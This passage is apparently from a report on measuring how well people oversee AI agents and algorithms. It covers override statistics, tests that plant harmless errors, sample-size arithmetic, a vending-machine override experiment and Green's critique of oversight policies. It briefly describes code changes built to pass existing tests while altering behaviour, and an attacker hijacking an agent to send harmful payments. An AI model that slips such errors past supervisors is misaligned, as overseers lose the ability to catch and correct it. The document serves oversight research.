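| Good actions that people stop | 0 | 10 (1.25%) |
| Total overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong actions that take effect | 0 | 180 |

System A has an accurate agent and a perfect supervisor. In system B, the agent gets one action in five wrong and the supervisor misses nine errors out of ten.

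Some official guidance nevertheless treats frequent disagreement as a sign of real oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites European and UK guidance under which an algorithm's decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with it too often. Constant agreement is a reason for suspicion, but a minimum override rate would be a poor remedy, because the supervisor of system A already stops every error and could meet a 5 per cent target only by stopping good actions.

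Reviewing the actions people stopped, and a random sample of those that went ahead, helps to tell the cases apart. All 30 overrides in system A were correct, compared with 20 of the 30 in system B. Of the 970 actions that went ahead in system B, 180 were wrong, so a random sample of 50 would almost certainly contain several errors. When errors are rare, the sample has to be much larger. If 1.7 per cent of the actions that went ahead were wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain no errors about 42 per cent of the time.

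### Testing with planted errors

An organisation can measure the detection rate more directly by planting errors and counting how many of them people stop. Airport security does this by inserting false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Anthropic used the method for coding agents in a test with 1,053 paid testers.

The planted action must be harmless even if nobody stops it. The Anthropic test changed only the text of the prompt. That is safe in a test environment, but in a real project a person who approved the false text would also authorise the original command without seeing it. It is safer to add a separate action that does nothing when it runs. The system should reveal the test as soon as the window closes, so that nobody tries to restore files that were never deleted. A marker in the log, hidden from the supervisor until the test is revealed, keeps test actions out of the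 ordinary statistics.

Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. They also need a rule to treat every suspicious action as real, because tests make oversight worse if they lead someone to dismiss a dangerous command as "probably a test."

A good planted error looks like the agent's ordinary mistakes. Another part of AgentMonBench shows one way to make such errors. Sun and colleagues made five changes to the code of each of 100 projects, so that it no longer did what its documentation described. They kept a change only if the code still passed its existing tests but failed a new test written for that change. One change replaced an exact comparison of answers with a looser one, which alters what an evaluation score means. Such changes can be hard to spot. With plain access to the code, the eight models' average scores for explaining them ranged from 0.125 to 0.69 out of 1, even though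 the models were told that each project had exactly five.

A test of human override also needs people to make the decisions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks a robot's actions, and reports that the software intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions in simulation. Its test of human override used randomly generated approvals. This can show that the software obeys a refusal, but not whether a person would have refused the right actions.

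#### How many errors to plant, and how often

The number of trials depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a detection rate d and a margin of error e, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level:

n = 1.96² × d × (1 − d) / e²

With d at 14 per cent and e at 5 percentage points, n is about 185, and the estimate would range from roughly 9 to 19 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials, or about 740.

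The formula assumes independent trials. If the same person sees several planted errors, the results are correlated, because a careful person tends to catch more of them than a careless one. With four planted errors per person and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, the organisation needs 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many trials, or 296 trials spread over 74 people.

Testing at a realistic error rate is slow. If one deletion in 500 is wrong and the organisation plants errors at the same rate, 185 trials take 92,500 actions. Fifty programmers whose agents each take 1,000 actions a month would need almost two months. Planting one error in every 50 actions would cut this to less than a week, but people who see errors that often will probably look harder than they normally do. The faster test still gives a useful optimistic estimate. If people catch only 14 per cent of errors when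 errors are common, a designer has little reason to expect them to catch a larger share when errors are rare.

#### Reading the results

Suppose an organisation plants 185 wrong actions in a system that proceeds by default, with these invented results:

| What happened | Planted actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had the notice displayed | 65 | 35% |
| Person objected in time | 26 | 14% |
| Person objected too late | 11 | 6% |
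| Person approved the action | 8 | 4% |
| Notice displayed, no response | 75 | 41% |

The detection rate is 26 out of 185, or 14 per cent. Among the 120 notices that reached a screen, it is 22 per cent. Both rates are useful, but only the overall rate measures the protection the system provides, because an agent's mistakes take effect whether or not anyone is at the screen. An organisation that tested only people who were present would report the higher rate and overestimate how well its safeguard works.

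If all 11 late objections had arrived in time, as they might have with a longer window, the detection rate would have been 20 per cent. Some of the people who left the 75 other notices unanswered may have read them and seen nothing wrong, so those notices need a different remedy, such as a clearer description of the effect. The people who gave the eight approvals are worth interviewing, because they looked at a wrong action and approved it.

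The average response time among people who objected doesn't measure how long supervisors need to recognise an error, because it leaves out cases in which nobody objected. If 37 people objected after an average of 40 seconds and nobody objected in another 148 cases, the organisation should report that average together with the share who never responded. It also needs the time from the objection to the action's last effect, which the acceptance tests for stop controls measure.

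A measured detection rate also makes it possible to estimate the agent's error rate from ordinary override data. Suppose reviewers find that 20 overrides per 1,000 actions were correct, as in system B. If people catch 14 per cent of errors, the agent makes about 20 / 0.14, or 143, errors per 1,000 actions. Allowing for the margin of error in the detection rate, the range is about 105 to 222. This estimate is valid only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones. If the planted errors are more obvious, the true error count is higher.

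### A limit on overrides in vending machines

An organisation can sometimes measure what overrides achieve without knowing which individual actions were wrong. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised field experiment at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 vending machines, where an AI system decided how much of each product to stock. The researchers assigned 553 workers to one of three arrangements: no overrides, unrestricted overrides, or at most two downward overrides per machine. A downward override reduces the amount the system planned to stock.

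| Arrangement | Inventory | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | Down 1.95% | Down 1.19% |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | Down 1.28% | No harm found |

Workers with unlimited overrides removed some stock that customers would have bought. With a limit of two overrides, workers achieved about two thirds of the reduction in inventory without harming sales. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to workers choosing products where a change was more worthwhile. The gains were largest among experienced workers and for products with higher incentives or growing sales.

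The experiment is strong evidence that more overriding isn't always better. It also shows the advantage of judging overrides by their results, because in the log alone, the workers who overrode freely would have looked like the more active supervisors.

The same limit could be dangerous for an agent that deletes files or sends payments. A wrong stock decision loses a few sales or leaves a few drinks unsold, and the worker can correct it on the next visit. Harmful actions can also come in clusters. If an attacker takes control of an agent and uses it to attempt five harmful payments, a supervisor who recognises all five could stop only two. The supervisor might let the first payment through to save an override for something worse.

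If people object often to a safety-critical agent, it should stop sooner, for example by pausing the whole job after the third objection. Limiting the number of overrides makes more sense when they weaken protection, such as by allowing an action that an automated reviewer has blocked. A user allowed two such overrides a day would have a reason to choose them carefully, and after the second, any other blocked action would stay blocked.

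### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills, and found two flaws. First, most research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require. Second, because policymakers assume they can, the policies make flawed algorithms acceptable. They give agencies what Green calls "a false sense of security" and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the employees who operate it.

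Green's example from the courts is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score, COMPAS, at sentencing if they kept their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is, the protection depends on judges recognising when the score is wrong. He concludes that courts have little evidence that a judge's oversight justifies using a score they wouldn't otherwise trust.

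After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have checked the match more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the system. A log that names the person who clicked, but not the person who set the rule or bought the software, would make it easier to blame operators for a system's failures.

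Measuring how many planted errors supervisors catch answers part of Green's criticism. The first flaw he identifies is an empirical claim, and this test can check it for a particular system and its actual supervisors. If they caught 14 per cent, the agency would find it hard to present the override button as its main safeguard. For the test to have consequences, the agency has to set the minimum acceptable rate in advance and say whether it will redesign or withdraw the system if supervisors fall short. This is close to Green's proposal, which would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before using an algorithm.

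A high detection rate would still leave his other questions unanswered. It can't establish that the police should use facial recognition or that a sentence should depend on a risk score, and it doesn't make an employee responsible for a system that someone else chose.

Green's view of what people can do may also be too pessimistic for some kinds of work. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 observations in child protection, where workers decided which reports of possible harm to investigate. When workers could see an algorithm's assessment, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent. The workers didn't simply follow the algorithm, and Grimon and Mills calculate that workers using it would also do better than the algorithm alone. Because the workers made each decision themselves, the trial doesn't show that people would catch errors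 in a system that proceeds unless someone objects. It does show that a public agency can test how well people and software work together by measuring outcomes for the people it serves.
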